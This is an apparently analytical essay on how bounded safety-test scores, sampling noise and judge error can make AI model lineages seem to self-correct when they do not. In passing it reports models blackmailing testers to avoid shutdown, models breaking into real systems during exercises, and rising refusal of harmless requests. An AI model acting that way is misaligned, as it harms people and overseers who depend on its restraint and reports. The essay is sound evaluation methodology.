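Suppose a developer gives two safety tests to a model with a trait of 2. The model scores 88% on the easier test, which has a difficulty of 0, and 12% on the harder one, which has a difficulty of 4. If the trait follows a random walk with σ = 0.5, the model's successor should on average score one percentage point lower on the easier test and one percentage point higher on the harder one. The lineage would then appear to be returning to a trait of 0 on the easier test and 4 on the harder one, but these values are the difficulties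 of the prompts. A real basin would have its fixed point at the same trait level whichever prompts the developer chose.

The apparent speed of return also depends on the test. Tests that separate good models from bad ones over a narrow range of the trait have a steeper curve. Making the curve twice as steep has the same effect as doubling σ. In the example, that raises the false contraction rate near the midpoint from about 0.06 to 0.17. Two laboratories could therefore measure the same lineage and report different fixed points and different rates of return without either making a mistake.

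On other scales, the false fixed point lies halfway between the limits if the curve is symmetrical, so it is 5.5 for a judge rating from 1 to 10. On an asymmetrical curve, it lies at the steepest point, because the curvature changes sign there.

### Averages and medians near the limits

Most published scores are far from 50%, and close to a limit the failure rate, 1 − y, is easier to follow. Near the ceiling, the failure rate is almost exactly e^(−(θ − b)), so a step of a given size in the trait multiplies it by a constant. With steps of 0.5, a rise multiplies the failure rate by 0.61 and a fall multiplies it by 1.65. A rise followed by a fall returns the failure rate to where it started, but the average of the two factors is 1.13. If the steps are normally distributed, the average factor is e^(σ²/2), which is also 1.13 for σ = 0.5.

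The average failure rate therefore grows by about 13% per generation, while the median stays the same because half of all lineages have improved and half have got worse. If the trait behind GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% failure rate against hidden instructions drifted at random with σ = 0.5 per generation, after ten generations the average failure rate would be about 0.7% and the median still 0.21%. Fewer than a quarter of lineages would be above the average. Averaging failure rates across several product lines would make alignment appear to get worse even though the typical line had not changed.

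The steps are larger for the rates of outside access in Anthropic's weakened sandbox, which were 39%, 21% and 3.1%. The two falls are almost equal in percentage points, but in log-odds, log(y/(1 − y)), they are 0.88 and 2.12. If the next step in log-odds is equally likely to go up or down and has a typical size of 1.6, the expected rate for the next model is about 8%, close to the 9% that a hard floor implies. The average would move away from the limit even though the typical model would not, since half of all such successors would score below 3.1%.

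### Many generations

Compounding the one-step formula over many generations gives misleading results. After T generations, the trait has moved by a normally distributed amount with variance Tσ², so the expected score is the average of the logistic curve over that distribution. This average has no simple exact formula, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives a good approximation in three steps.

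1. Replace the logistic curve by a normal distribution function with the same slope at the midpoint. The logistic curve has slope 1/4 there and the normal function Φ has slope 1/√(2π), so the replacement is Φ(θ√(π/8)).
2. Average it over the spread of the trait. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Averaging over a normally distributed trait just adds a second normal draw, and the variances add. The result is again a normal distribution function, with its slope divided by √(1 + πTσ²/8).
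3. Turn the normal function back into a logistic curve.

For a test of difficulty 0, a lineage that starts at θ₀ therefore has an expected score of about

1/(1 + e^(−θ₀/√(1 + πTσ²/8)))

This is the original curve stretched horizontally. Near the midpoint, the expected final score plotted against the initial score has a slope of 1/√(1 + πTσ²/8).

The replacement in the first step is close but not exact. According to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021), the two curves never differ by more than 0.02. Daunizeau fitted the constant by simulation and got 0.368, compared with π/8 (about 0.393) in the derivation. His version has a relative error below 2% for variances up to 256.

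The table gives the slope for σ = 0.5. Its last column shows how much of a deviation would remain if each generation really retained 0.9375 of it.

| Generations | Formula | Numerical integration | Constant retention of 0.9375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

The half-life of eleven generations is wrong even for the average score, which takes about thirty generations to lose half of its deviation. The average slows down because lineages leave the middle of the scale, where the false pull acts, and spend more time near the limits, where the expected change is close to zero. A lineage that starts at 90% has an expected score of about 83% after ten generations and still about 66% after a hundred, while its median score stays at 90% throughout.

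### Where the scores end up

Scores would gather around a real fixed point, but they spread away from the false one. Suppose many lineages start at exactly 50% with σ = 0.5. Their scores first form a single peak at 50%, which becomes flat after eight generations, when the variance of the trait reaches 2. The peak then splits into two that move outwards, leaving a dip at 50%. After a hundred generations, the average score is still 50%, but about 56% of the lineages score above 95% or below 5%, and only 6% score between 40% and 60%.

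Ecologists know this process from competition between species. Dean and Shnerb (2020), in *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution*, consider a forest with two kinds of tree. Each season, one species randomly produces either ten times as many seeds per tree as its rival or a tenth as many. If every tree dies each season and seedlings fill all the gaps, the log-odds of a species' share follow a random walk. A species with 90% of the forest will have either 98.9% or 47.4% the next season. The average is 73%, which is much closer to an even split. But one species almost always ends up dominating the forest, because a rare species' share changes by tiny amounts and stays small for a long time. Dean and Shnerb call this diffusive trapping.

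If only half of the trees die each season, the average share falls from 90% to 82%. This pull is weaker than with complete replacement, but the forest keeps both species. When a species is rare, a good season multiplies its numbers by 5.5 and a bad one by 0.55, so a good season and a bad one together roughly triple them. With complete replacement, the factors are 10 and 0.1, which cancel, so that forest has no lasting tendency to return despite its stronger average pull. The size of an average pull on a bounded scale is therefore a poor guide to stability.

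The tendency to stay near one end also appears in records of yes-or-no outcomes. In *Nonstationary Binary Choice* (1999), Phillips and Park study choices whose probability depends on a random walk through a logistic or similar curve. They prove that in long series the share of "yes" outcomes follows an arcsine law, so shares near 0 and 1 are the most likely and shares near one half the least. For a lineage in which each generation passes or fails a review, the law gives a 41% chance that at least nine tenths of the verdicts are the same. A long run of passes can therefore come from a wandering trait, even though it looks like a settled disposition.

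### Unit-root tests after a transformation

Econometricians encountered this problem because they routinely transform their data, usually by taking logarithms, before testing for a random walk. Granger and Hallman (1991), in *Nonlinear Transformations of Integrated Time Series*, studied how this affects the tests. An integrated series wanders as a random walk does, though its changes may be correlated. Hallman (1990), in *Cointegration and Transformed Series*, summarises their finding that the usual Dickey–Fuller tests perform badly on a nonlinear transformation of such a series. If the trait is a random walk, the scores are such a transformation. Granger and Hallman proposed a test that uses the ranks of the values, so it gives the same answer under any transformation that preserves order.

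Hallman also showed that a stable relationship between two series can disappear when the scale changes. In the United States, gross national product tended to stay near 1.65 times the M2 money supply, so the difference between their logarithms was fairly stable. In dollars, the typical gap between gross national product and 1.65 times M2 grew as both series grew exponentially.

A failed test does not make a transformed random walk stationary. Corradi (1995), in a reply also titled *Nonlinear Transformations of Integrated Time Series*, proved that any strictly increasing or decreasing transformation of a random walk keeps a long memory, meaning that its distant past never becomes irrelevant. This includes the logistic curve, which is strictly increasing. The slope table shows this persistence. After a hundred generations, 30% of an initial deviation near the midpoint is still visible in the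 expected score, whereas a real pull of the same initial strength would have left 0.2%. In this respect, gradual flattening is less misleading than confinement between hard limits, which eventually removes the influence of a walk's starting point.

The choice of scale can change whether a variable looks stationary. Franses and McAleer (1998), in *Testing for Unit Roots and Non-linear Transformations*, say that variables commonly look stationary in logarithms but non-stationary in their original units. They developed a check that adds one variable to the augmented Dickey–Fuller regression. A large t ratio on that variable suggests that the analyst has used the wrong scale. The check covers the Box–Cox family of transformations, which includes the original units, logarithms, and powers in between, such as square roots.

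Franses and Koop (1998), in *On the sensitivity of unit root inference to nonlinear data transformations*, went further and estimated the transformation and the unit root together. They applied the method to the 14 American economic series that Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had made a standard test case. They found that the conclusions could be very sensitive to the transformation, and that taking logarithms was not always justified. Neither method applies directly to a score with limits at both ends, because the Box–Cox family doesn't include the logit, the transformation that undoes a logistic curve.

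A score with no pull can also reflect a trait that has one, as an example from population genetics shows. In *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, Kimura (1962) considered a gene whose advantage varies at random between generations and is zero on average. In his model, the expected change in the gene's frequency is zero at every level. A gene at 90% has a 90% chance of eventually getting close to 100% and a 10% chance of nearly disappearing. If its log-odds followed a random walk instead, the two chances would approach 50% each.

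In a large population, the random steps have the same size in both models, but in Kimura's model the log-odds also drift away from the midpoint. This drift is about ½σ²(2y − 1) per generation, or 0.1 when σ = 0.5 and the frequency is 90%, and it exactly offsets the effect of the curve. If alignment scores moved in the same way, a regression on a long enough record would estimate k as zero and suggest a random walk, even though the trait behind the scores was moving further from the test's midpoint.

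## Steady improvement that looks like convergence

A gradually flattening curve creates little apparent pull among high-scoring models when the trait wanders at random, but a strong pull when the trait improves steadily. Suppose that developers fix some problems in every generation, so that θ has an upward trend of μ. Nothing in the process compensates for earlier errors, but the score approaches 100% just as it would if every error were shrinking.

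### Halving the failure rate

Near the ceiling, a trend that raises the trait by μ per generation multiplies the failure rate by about e^(−μ) each time. For μ = ln 2, or about 0.69, the failure rate roughly halves each generation. The table starts from a score of 50% on a logistic test of difficulty 0, so the failure rate falls by less than half at first.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
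| Trait | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Failure rate | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Failure rate as a share of the previous one | – | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

A basin with a fixed point at a score of 100% and a retention of 0.5 would halve the failure rate every generation, and the last row is approaching that pattern. A regression of change on level over these six scores gives a k of 0.31 and a fixed point of 106%. No model can score 106%, so a careful analyst would doubt the fitted line. But the same regression on the scores from generations 4 to 8 gives a k of 0.48 and a fixed point of 100.0%, which look reasonable.

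For small steps, the score changes by about μ·y(1 − y) per generation. This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards the limit that its environment can support, and it has a stable fixed point at y = 1. The score therefore does converge, but only because the scoring curve flattens there.

If the trait itself has a basin, its fixed point is finite, so the failure rate levels off above zero. This difference takes a long time to show. Suppose a second lineage also starts at a trait of 0, but has a fixed point at 5, and each generation keeps 0.8 of the previous generation's deviation from it. Its failure rates are 50, 27, 14, 8, 5 and 3%, much like those in the table. After ten generations, its failure rate is 1.1% and that of the lineage with a trend is 0.1%, so their scores are 98.9% and 99.9%.

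Some earlier models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, says that the rate of such "agentic misalignment" fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. The essay credits simple interventions, such as new training examples. That would fit steady improvement by engineers at least as well as it would fit a lineage of models that corrects itself. Once the rate is near zero, it also looks much the same whether the trait is still improving, has stopped changing or is getting slightly worse.

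*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) similarly concludes from rates near a limit that behaviour is more stable within a model family than between families, though it cautions that this may not hold for future generations. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two of Meta's open models, the rate of harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% while the rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. The rise in refusals is about 0.28 in log-odds. The same log-odds increase would have raised a harmful compliance rate of 0.12% only to about 0.16%, so the two tendencies may have changed by the same amount.

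### Two lineages that seem to draw level

A trend can also make two lineages appear to converge on each other. Suppose one starts with a trait value of 0 and the other with 2, and both then improve by 3.

| | At the start | After both improve by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50% and 88% | 95% and 99% |
| Gap in score | 38 points | 4 points |
| Gap in trait | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 4.2 | 7.1 |

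The weaker lineage is still as far behind in underlying alignment as before, and it now fails seven times as often as the stronger one, up from four times. But the gap in score shrinks about ninefold, so someone who saw only the scores might think that both lineages were approaching the same fixed point. On a harder test, with a difficulty of 6, the same improvement would raise the scores from 0.2% and 1.8% to 5% and 27%. The gap would grow about fourteenfold, and the lineages would seem to be moving apart.

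Pass rates in education have the same problem, because the pass mark acts like the test's difficulty. According to a report on American states' tests covered in Education Week (2009), gaps between groups of pupils can look wider or narrower depending on where a state sets the mark. Measured by changes in scores instead, the gaps narrowed in 59% of 579 trend lines and widened in 37%. In the Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps*, Matt Di Carlo compared the two measures on a national mathematics test between 2009 and 2011. They gave different trends for the gap between poorer and better-off pupils in a quarter of states, and opposite trends in five states.

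Psychologists call the general problem a removable interaction. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a paper on why people tend to believe statements they have met before, explains that two influences can add up on an unbounded scale and still seem to weaken or strengthen each other on a probability scale. For the two lineages, the head start and the later improvement add up in the trait, but in the score the improvement seems to cancel most of the head start.

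*Alignment is not solved* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in automated audits. But models that look equal on one test can differ widely on another. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it found its standard single-turn tests saturated and wrote harder versions. On the standard set of harmless requests, four Claude models refused between 0.09% and 0.83%. On the harder set, which wrapped the requests in elaborate justifications, the rates ranged from 0.04% to 8.50%.

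The order changed as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from the lowest refusal rate to the highest, because it tended to treat a detailed justification as a sign of deception. If both tests measured a single trait, the harder one could spread the models out but could not reorder them, apart from chance. (The harder set was also in English only and left out one topic, which probably explains part of the change for Opus 4.6.)

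Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption of a single trait in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They examined four sets of harmful prompts in HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests, and found three saturated, with average pass rates of 92 to 94%. For the fourth, HarmBench, they fitted statistical models to the results of 81 language models on 398 prompts and compared how well each predicted held-out results. The best statistical model with one trait had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. A single θ is therefore a simplification, at least for HarmBench, and two lineages with the same average may differ on each type of request.

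As models approach a test's maximum score, the test eventually can't even rank them reliably. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, a 2026 paper on measuring traits, simulated people taking a fixed test and raised their average ability until 24.7% of them had perfect scores. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation, which measures how well the test put people in the right order, fell from 0.545 to 0.276. A bounded trait scale did no better than an unbounded one, because no scale can distinguish people who gave identical answers.

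### After a setback

A trend and a basin differ in practice when something pushes a lineage off course. Suppose a training mistake lowers one copy of a model by 1 on the trait scale while another copy stays at 2. If both improve by ln 2 per generation, the damaged lineage stays 1 behind permanently and reaches every level about 1.4 generations late. In a basin with a fixed point at 2 and a retention of 0.6, the undamaged copy stays at 2 and the damaged one catches up.

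| Generations after the push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: gap in trait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trend: gap in score (points) | 15.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Basin: gap in trait | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Basin: gap in score (points) | 15.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

After five generations, the copies' scores are less than a point apart in both cases. A displacement experiment that compared only scores near the ceiling would show a recovery either way. So would an experiment in which models repeatedly train on their own outputs while some other process improves them.

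A lineage can also have both a trend and a pull, if the pull is towards a rising line instead of a fixed value. The damaged copy would then catch up with the untouched copy while both kept improving. Improvement in the untouched copy therefore doesn't rule out a pull, and the analyst needs to know whether the gap in the trait closes.

Returning to an old score is even weaker evidence of a pull toward a fixed point, because steady improvement alone can bring the score back. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, three successive OpenAI models scored 97.1%, 99.8% and 96.3% on one test. The final drop was only 3.5 points, but the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. If the next model scores 99.8%, readers may well call that self-correction. To show such a pull, the model would have to reach the level it would have had without the setback. Nobody can observe that level without a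 copy of the lineage that avoided the setback.

### When the failure rate is what matters

Someone who runs a deployed model could object that the score is the right thing to study because it reflects the failures that harm people. On this view, the trait and any gap in log-odds are statistical conveniences.

Researchers in other fields also disagree about which scale to use. *To transform or not to transform* discusses experiments in which people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. In its example, the related word speeds up younger adults by 100 milliseconds (from 700 to 600) and older adults by 130 (from 910 to 780). Taking logarithms makes the two effects equal. Researchers who want to know how long mental operations take would say that the logarithm hides a real difference. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, a paper on statistical models of memory, describes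 advantages of both probability and unbounded scales. A change from 0.85 to 0.95 is larger on an unbounded scale than one from 0.55 to 0.65 (almost three times as large in log-odds), but probabilities are easier to interpret.

Measurement theory gives the objection some support. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) lists relative frequencies, such as failure rates, among the quantities on an "absolute" scale, which permits no change of units. A claim that two changes in a trait are equal needs more justification. The paper gives the example of a thermometer that rises from 30 to 31°F and later falls from 45 to 44°F. Showing that the temperature changed by the same amount both times requires a theory of the thermometer. For alignment scores, the logistic curve serves as that theory, but it is only an assumption.

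A different curve would give a different answer. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* notes that if the lines on a graph do not cross, some order-preserving change of scale removes the interaction between them. So if two lineages never become equal or swap order, an analyst could find a scale on which the gap between them stays constant. But whether two copies end up exactly equal does not depend on the scale, so asking whether a damaged lineage ever catches up does not require the logistic curve.

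The fall in the failure rate is real and valuable. Over a billion harmful requests, a cut from 0.2% to 0.1% prevents a million harmful responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows that a model can look safe in a small test and still produce dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests. The paper uses the probability that each test query produces such an answer to forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries.

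A falling failure rate does not show that the lineage would recover from a setback. If the trait is only following an upward trend, then after a loss of 1 in the trait, every later generation near the ceiling has about 2.7 times as many failures as it would otherwise have had. Few people will notice the excess failures while the rates are falling quickly. If developers run out of fixes and the trend stops, the excess remains, whereas a basin of attraction would remove it without further fixes.

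A low failure rate on a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in harder conditions. Suppose a real situation is as demanding as a test with a difficulty of 4. The two lineages that scored 95% and 99% on the easy test would behave well 27% and 73% of the time. The gap between them, which had shrunk to 4 points on the easy test, would be 46 points.

Anthropic's tests for Claude Fable 5.1 include a milder case of this. Without a system prompt, all five recent models tested on child safety responded harmlessly to at least 99.9% of single harmful requests. They behaved appropriately throughout only 84 to 89% of longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered towards harm. With the consumer chat service's system prompt, the four models available there did so in 96 to 100% of these conversations.

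Anthropic investigated four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises that the models had been told were simulated. It concluded that its audits before release had not revealed any sign of misbehaviour this severe. When it recreated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. That is a clear improvement, but nobody could have predicted a rate of 30% from scores close to the ceiling on ordinary tests.

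### Steady decline that looks like a stable low

If the trait falls by ln 2 per generation from a score of 50%, the scores are 50, 33, 20, 11, 6 and 3%. The declines get smaller, and a regression on later scores would place a stable fixed point near 0%. An observer might conclude that the lineage had reached a bad equilibrium and could get no worse, even though the trait was still falling by ln 2 per generation.

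The false equilibrium can also be above zero. If every model handles a fifth of the prompts safely, perhaps because those prompts are so easy that no model fails them, the floor is 20%. The same decline then gives 60, 47, 36, 29, 25 and 22%, which looks like a lineage settling at a mediocre level.

The mistake matters when developers try to repair a lineage. Lineages with traits of −3.5 and −10 score 3% and 0.005% on the original test, so both appear to have reached their lowest point. If developers find a remedy that adds ln 2 to the trait per generation, the first lineage returns to 50% in about five generations, while the second needs more than fourteen. The second still scores below 5% after ten generations, and the developers may well abandon a remedy that is working. If they persist, the score climbs from about 4% to 60% in the next five generations. The lineage would then appear to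 have escaped from a bad basin, although its trait had risen by the same amount in every generation since the remedy began.

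## Sampling noise near the ceiling

The scoring curves give a model's expected score. Its actual score also depends on chance, because developers test on a limited number of prompts and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A model that scores unusually well will therefore tend to score lower next time, even if the model hasn't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, happens on any scale, but near a ceiling it can account for most of the change in scores.

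### A lucky score and the one after it

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes how the team chose among checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, by their scores on 36 questions. When the team tested on 500 questions instead, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. With 36 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way, which is larger than most of the differences the team was trying to detect. The version that scored best in its family on the smaller test was still the best on the larger one.

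Choosing the best score makes the later fall more likely. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the winner's curse, an idea from auction theory, to AI leaderboards. Among equally good models, those near the top of a leaderboard tend to have scores that are too high, and those near the bottom tend to have scores that are too low. In one example, the paper's correction lowers a top score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%.

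A developer who tests several candidates and releases the best one runs a small leaderboard of this kind. Suppose five candidates each fail 1% of the time and the test has 500 prompts. The highest of the five scores will average about 99.5%. If the next generation is exactly as good but the developer tests only one model, its expected score is 99%, and the failure rate would seem to have doubled.

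### Why the ceiling makes it worse

Let y be a model's expected score on n independent prompts. The sampling error in its actual score has variance y(1 − y)/n. If the trait follows a random walk with steps of typical size σ, the expected score typically changes by about σ·y(1 − y), because y(1 − y) is the slope of the logistic curve. The variance of the true changes is the square of this, and dividing it by the variance of the sampling error gives

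R = nσ²·y(1 − y)

As a score y rises from 50% to 99%, y(1 − y) falls by a factor of 25. The true changes shrink by the same factor, but the sampling error shrinks only by a factor of 5, the square root of 25.

This noise makes scores seem to revert because each error affects two successive changes. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the sampling errors of three successive models, the first change in the score is the true change plus e₂ − e₁, and the second is the true change plus e₃ − e₂. A lucky second score (a positive e₂) therefore increases the first change and reduces the second. The covariance of the two changes is minus the sampling variance, and the variance of each is the true variance plus twice the sampling variance. Dividing one by the other gives

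correlation between successive changes = −1/(R + 2)

The table uses n = 500 and σ = 0.5. Nothing pulls on the trait in any row. The last column gives the contraction rate k of a noise-free process that reverts and has the same correlation, which for such a process is −k/2.

| Expected score | Typical true change (points) | Typical sampling error (points) | R | Correlation | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
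| 50% | 12.5 | 2.2 | 31 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.3 | 11 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.2 | −0.31 | 0.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.47 | 0.94 |

At 99%, the next generation reverses 31% of any change in score on average. Someone who treated the scores as exact could conclude that the lineage loses about three fifths of each deviation per generation. At 99.9%, a model gets full marks on 61% of tests. One extra failure lowers its score by 0.2 points, four times the typical true change, so nearly all the visible variation in the series is noise.

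Keeping the correlation weaker than −0.05 takes about 290 prompts at a score of 50%, 7,300 at 99% and 72,000 at 99.9%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used safety datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With 100 prompts, the correlation at 99% is −0.44.

### Using the same prompts every time

The formula assumes that each generation is tested on a fresh sample of prompts. If developers reuse the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises every generation's score about equally and has little effect on the changes between generations, but the variation in each model's answers remains.

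*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. When two similar models answered the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores was usually about y(1 − y)/n, half what separate sets of questions would give. Reusing prompts therefore roughly doubles R, which weakens the correlation from −0.31 to −0.22 at 99% but only from −0.47 to −0.44 at 99.9%. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the reduction may be different for refusals.

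Refusals vary between attempts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the answers are). A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. At temperature zero, where models almost always choose the likeliest next word, the match rate was 98.7%.

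### Noise that more prompts do not remove

Some errors, such as those from a judge's strictness, affect a whole test at once. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. One judge counted 87% of the answers as refusals and the other 80%. This is a difference of 0.49 in log-odds, so changing the judge would move the score about as much as moving to the next generation typically does in the table. Anthropic's automated audits have used a different judge for each generation, which could add an error of this kind every time.

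Judges can also label identical answers differently. In Larsen's experiment, one judge did this for 3.6% of identical pairs from Qwen 2.5 and 0.4% of those from Llama. This matters less because independent mistakes average out over many prompts.

The wording of the instructions is another shared source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined its effect using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the usual intervals, which ignore the wording and the choice of judge, did so less and less often as the sample grew. More data narrowed the intervals, but they were centred on a value that the particular judge and wording had shifted.

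The random seed used in training also affects the whole score. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small models several times, changing only the random seed, and tested each version on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one version of a Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another 0.82, a difference of 0.52 in log-odds. Wang explains that adding questions does not average this out, because a training seed can shift many answers together, whereas a seed used to generate answers affects each question separately.

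Whether a training seed causes reversion depends on what the next generation inherits. If developers continue training from the same weights, a lucky seed's effect can carry over and become part of the random walk. If they train each generation from scratch, the effect is lost, and the next model tends to return to the level that the training method usually produces. In that case the trait itself has moved back, even though nothing in the lineage corrected it.

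To include such noise in the formula, let ω be its typical size on the trait scale. The ratio becomes

R = σ² / (ω² + 1/(n·y(1 − y)))

and the correlation is still −1/(R + 2). However many prompts the test has, R can't exceed σ²/ω². The range of five normally distributed values is on average about 2.3 standard deviations, so the gap of 0.52 suggests an ω of roughly 0.22. That caps R at about 5, and the correlation is at least as strong as −0.14 at every score. This ω is probably too high for most models, since it comes from the worst case in the study and includes some randomness in the answers.

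On 500 prompts, an ω of 0.22 changes the correlation from −0.03 to −0.16 at 50%, but only from −0.31 to −0.33 at 99%. Training luck adds little near the ceiling because sampling error is already so large there.

Unlike sampling noise, the error from a judge's false alarms does not shrink near the ceiling. If the share of safe answers that a judge wrongly marks as harmful varies by half a percentage point between versions, this error is as large as the typical true change at a score of 99% and ten times as large at 99.9%.

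### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how often benchmarks can no longer separate the leading models. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get x, then used exp(−x²) as a saturation index. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when the benchmark clearly separates the models.

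On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. Akhtar and colleagues put the standard error at 3.4 points, so x is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. They classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as having high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

The count depends heavily on how the study estimates uncertainty. The study replaces n with √n to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, so 500 problems are treated as about 22. With the full 500, the standard error for MATH-500 is 0.7 points and the index falls to 0.14, which the study would class as low. When the study tested this change, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order remained similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

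A high index also doesn't always mean scores are near 100%. LiveBench had an index of 0.99, but its top models scored about 79%. Sampling noise causes much less apparent reversion at 79% than at 99%.

Age and the number of test items were the features most consistently linked to saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this is partly because the index uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of a similar age. Open-ended answers, non-templated questions and keeping the test private made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks were private. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated mainly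 because they were newer.

Most of these benchmarks measure general abilities, and only one, AIR-Bench, is plainly a safety test. Stewart and colleagues found that three of HELM Safety's four sets of harmful prompts were saturated. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was only 67%, but many of the models tested were weaker than the newest ones.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. If the models' tendencies to behave safely and to answer harmless questions both followed random walks with σ = 0.5, and each test had 500 prompts, the correlation between successive score changes would be about −0.26 for safety and −0.05 for harmless questions. Safety would seem to correct itself much more strongly because its score is closer to the ceiling.

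Readers often can't make this calculation from published results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Repeating the test

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers to each prompt. If the prompts stay the same, ten answers per prompt reduce the answer noise as much as using ten times as many prompts would. At 99.9%, ten answers per prompt raise R from 0.12 to 1.2 and weaken the correlation from −0.47 to −0.31, the value for a single answer at 99%. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate therefore requires ten times as many answers to keep the effect of the noise the same.

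The gains can be large on less saturated tests. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models tested on separate questions must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. When both models answer the same questions and their answers are averaged, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging the results of neighbouring checkpoints also helps. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this improved predictions of which model would turn out better when developers stopped a training run early.

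Repeating answers doesn't correct for a strict judge or unusual wording, so developers also need to vary the judge and the wording and average the results. Messing estimated each source of error to decide how to allocate a fixed number of model calls, and roughly halved the error on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Averaging out random variation in training would require several training runs per generation, which developers can rarely afford for a large model.

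### Modelling the error

An analyst can also allow for noise in the statistical test. Chan, Giannerini and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for threshold regulation in presence of measurement error*, show that a random walk measured with error is no longer a random walk, because each recorded change includes the new error minus the previous one. They therefore use an integrated moving-average process as the null hypothesis instead of a pure random walk. In their simulations, several existing tests had badly wrong false-alarm rates.

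Their own test checks for a process that wanders freely until it crosses a threshold and only then returns, as a lineage might in a basin with a wide, flat floor. They applied it to the daily real exchange rates of eurozone countries and found evidence that the rates return after crossing an extreme threshold.

The same model gives a better forecast than the latest score alone. With 500 prompts and σ = 0.5, the best forecast when scores are near 99% puts 65% of the weight on the latest score and 35% on the previous forecast. Near 99.9%, the weight on the latest score drops to 30%.

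Short records make it hard to estimate the noise and a real pull together, because both produce negative correlations between successive changes. A real pull also creates a correlation between changes two generations apart, which independent errors do not, but with k = 0.62 that correlation is only about −0.12 and would take nearly 300 generations to detect.

Analysts therefore need to estimate the noise separately, from the number of prompts and repeated runs. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about deciding product releases from test scores. Data from more past releases helps a team learn how scores relate to users' experience, but only a more precise test reduces uncertainty about the new product's score. A full model of the hidden trait could include these noise estimates along with the scoring curve.

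### Measuring level and change on separate halves

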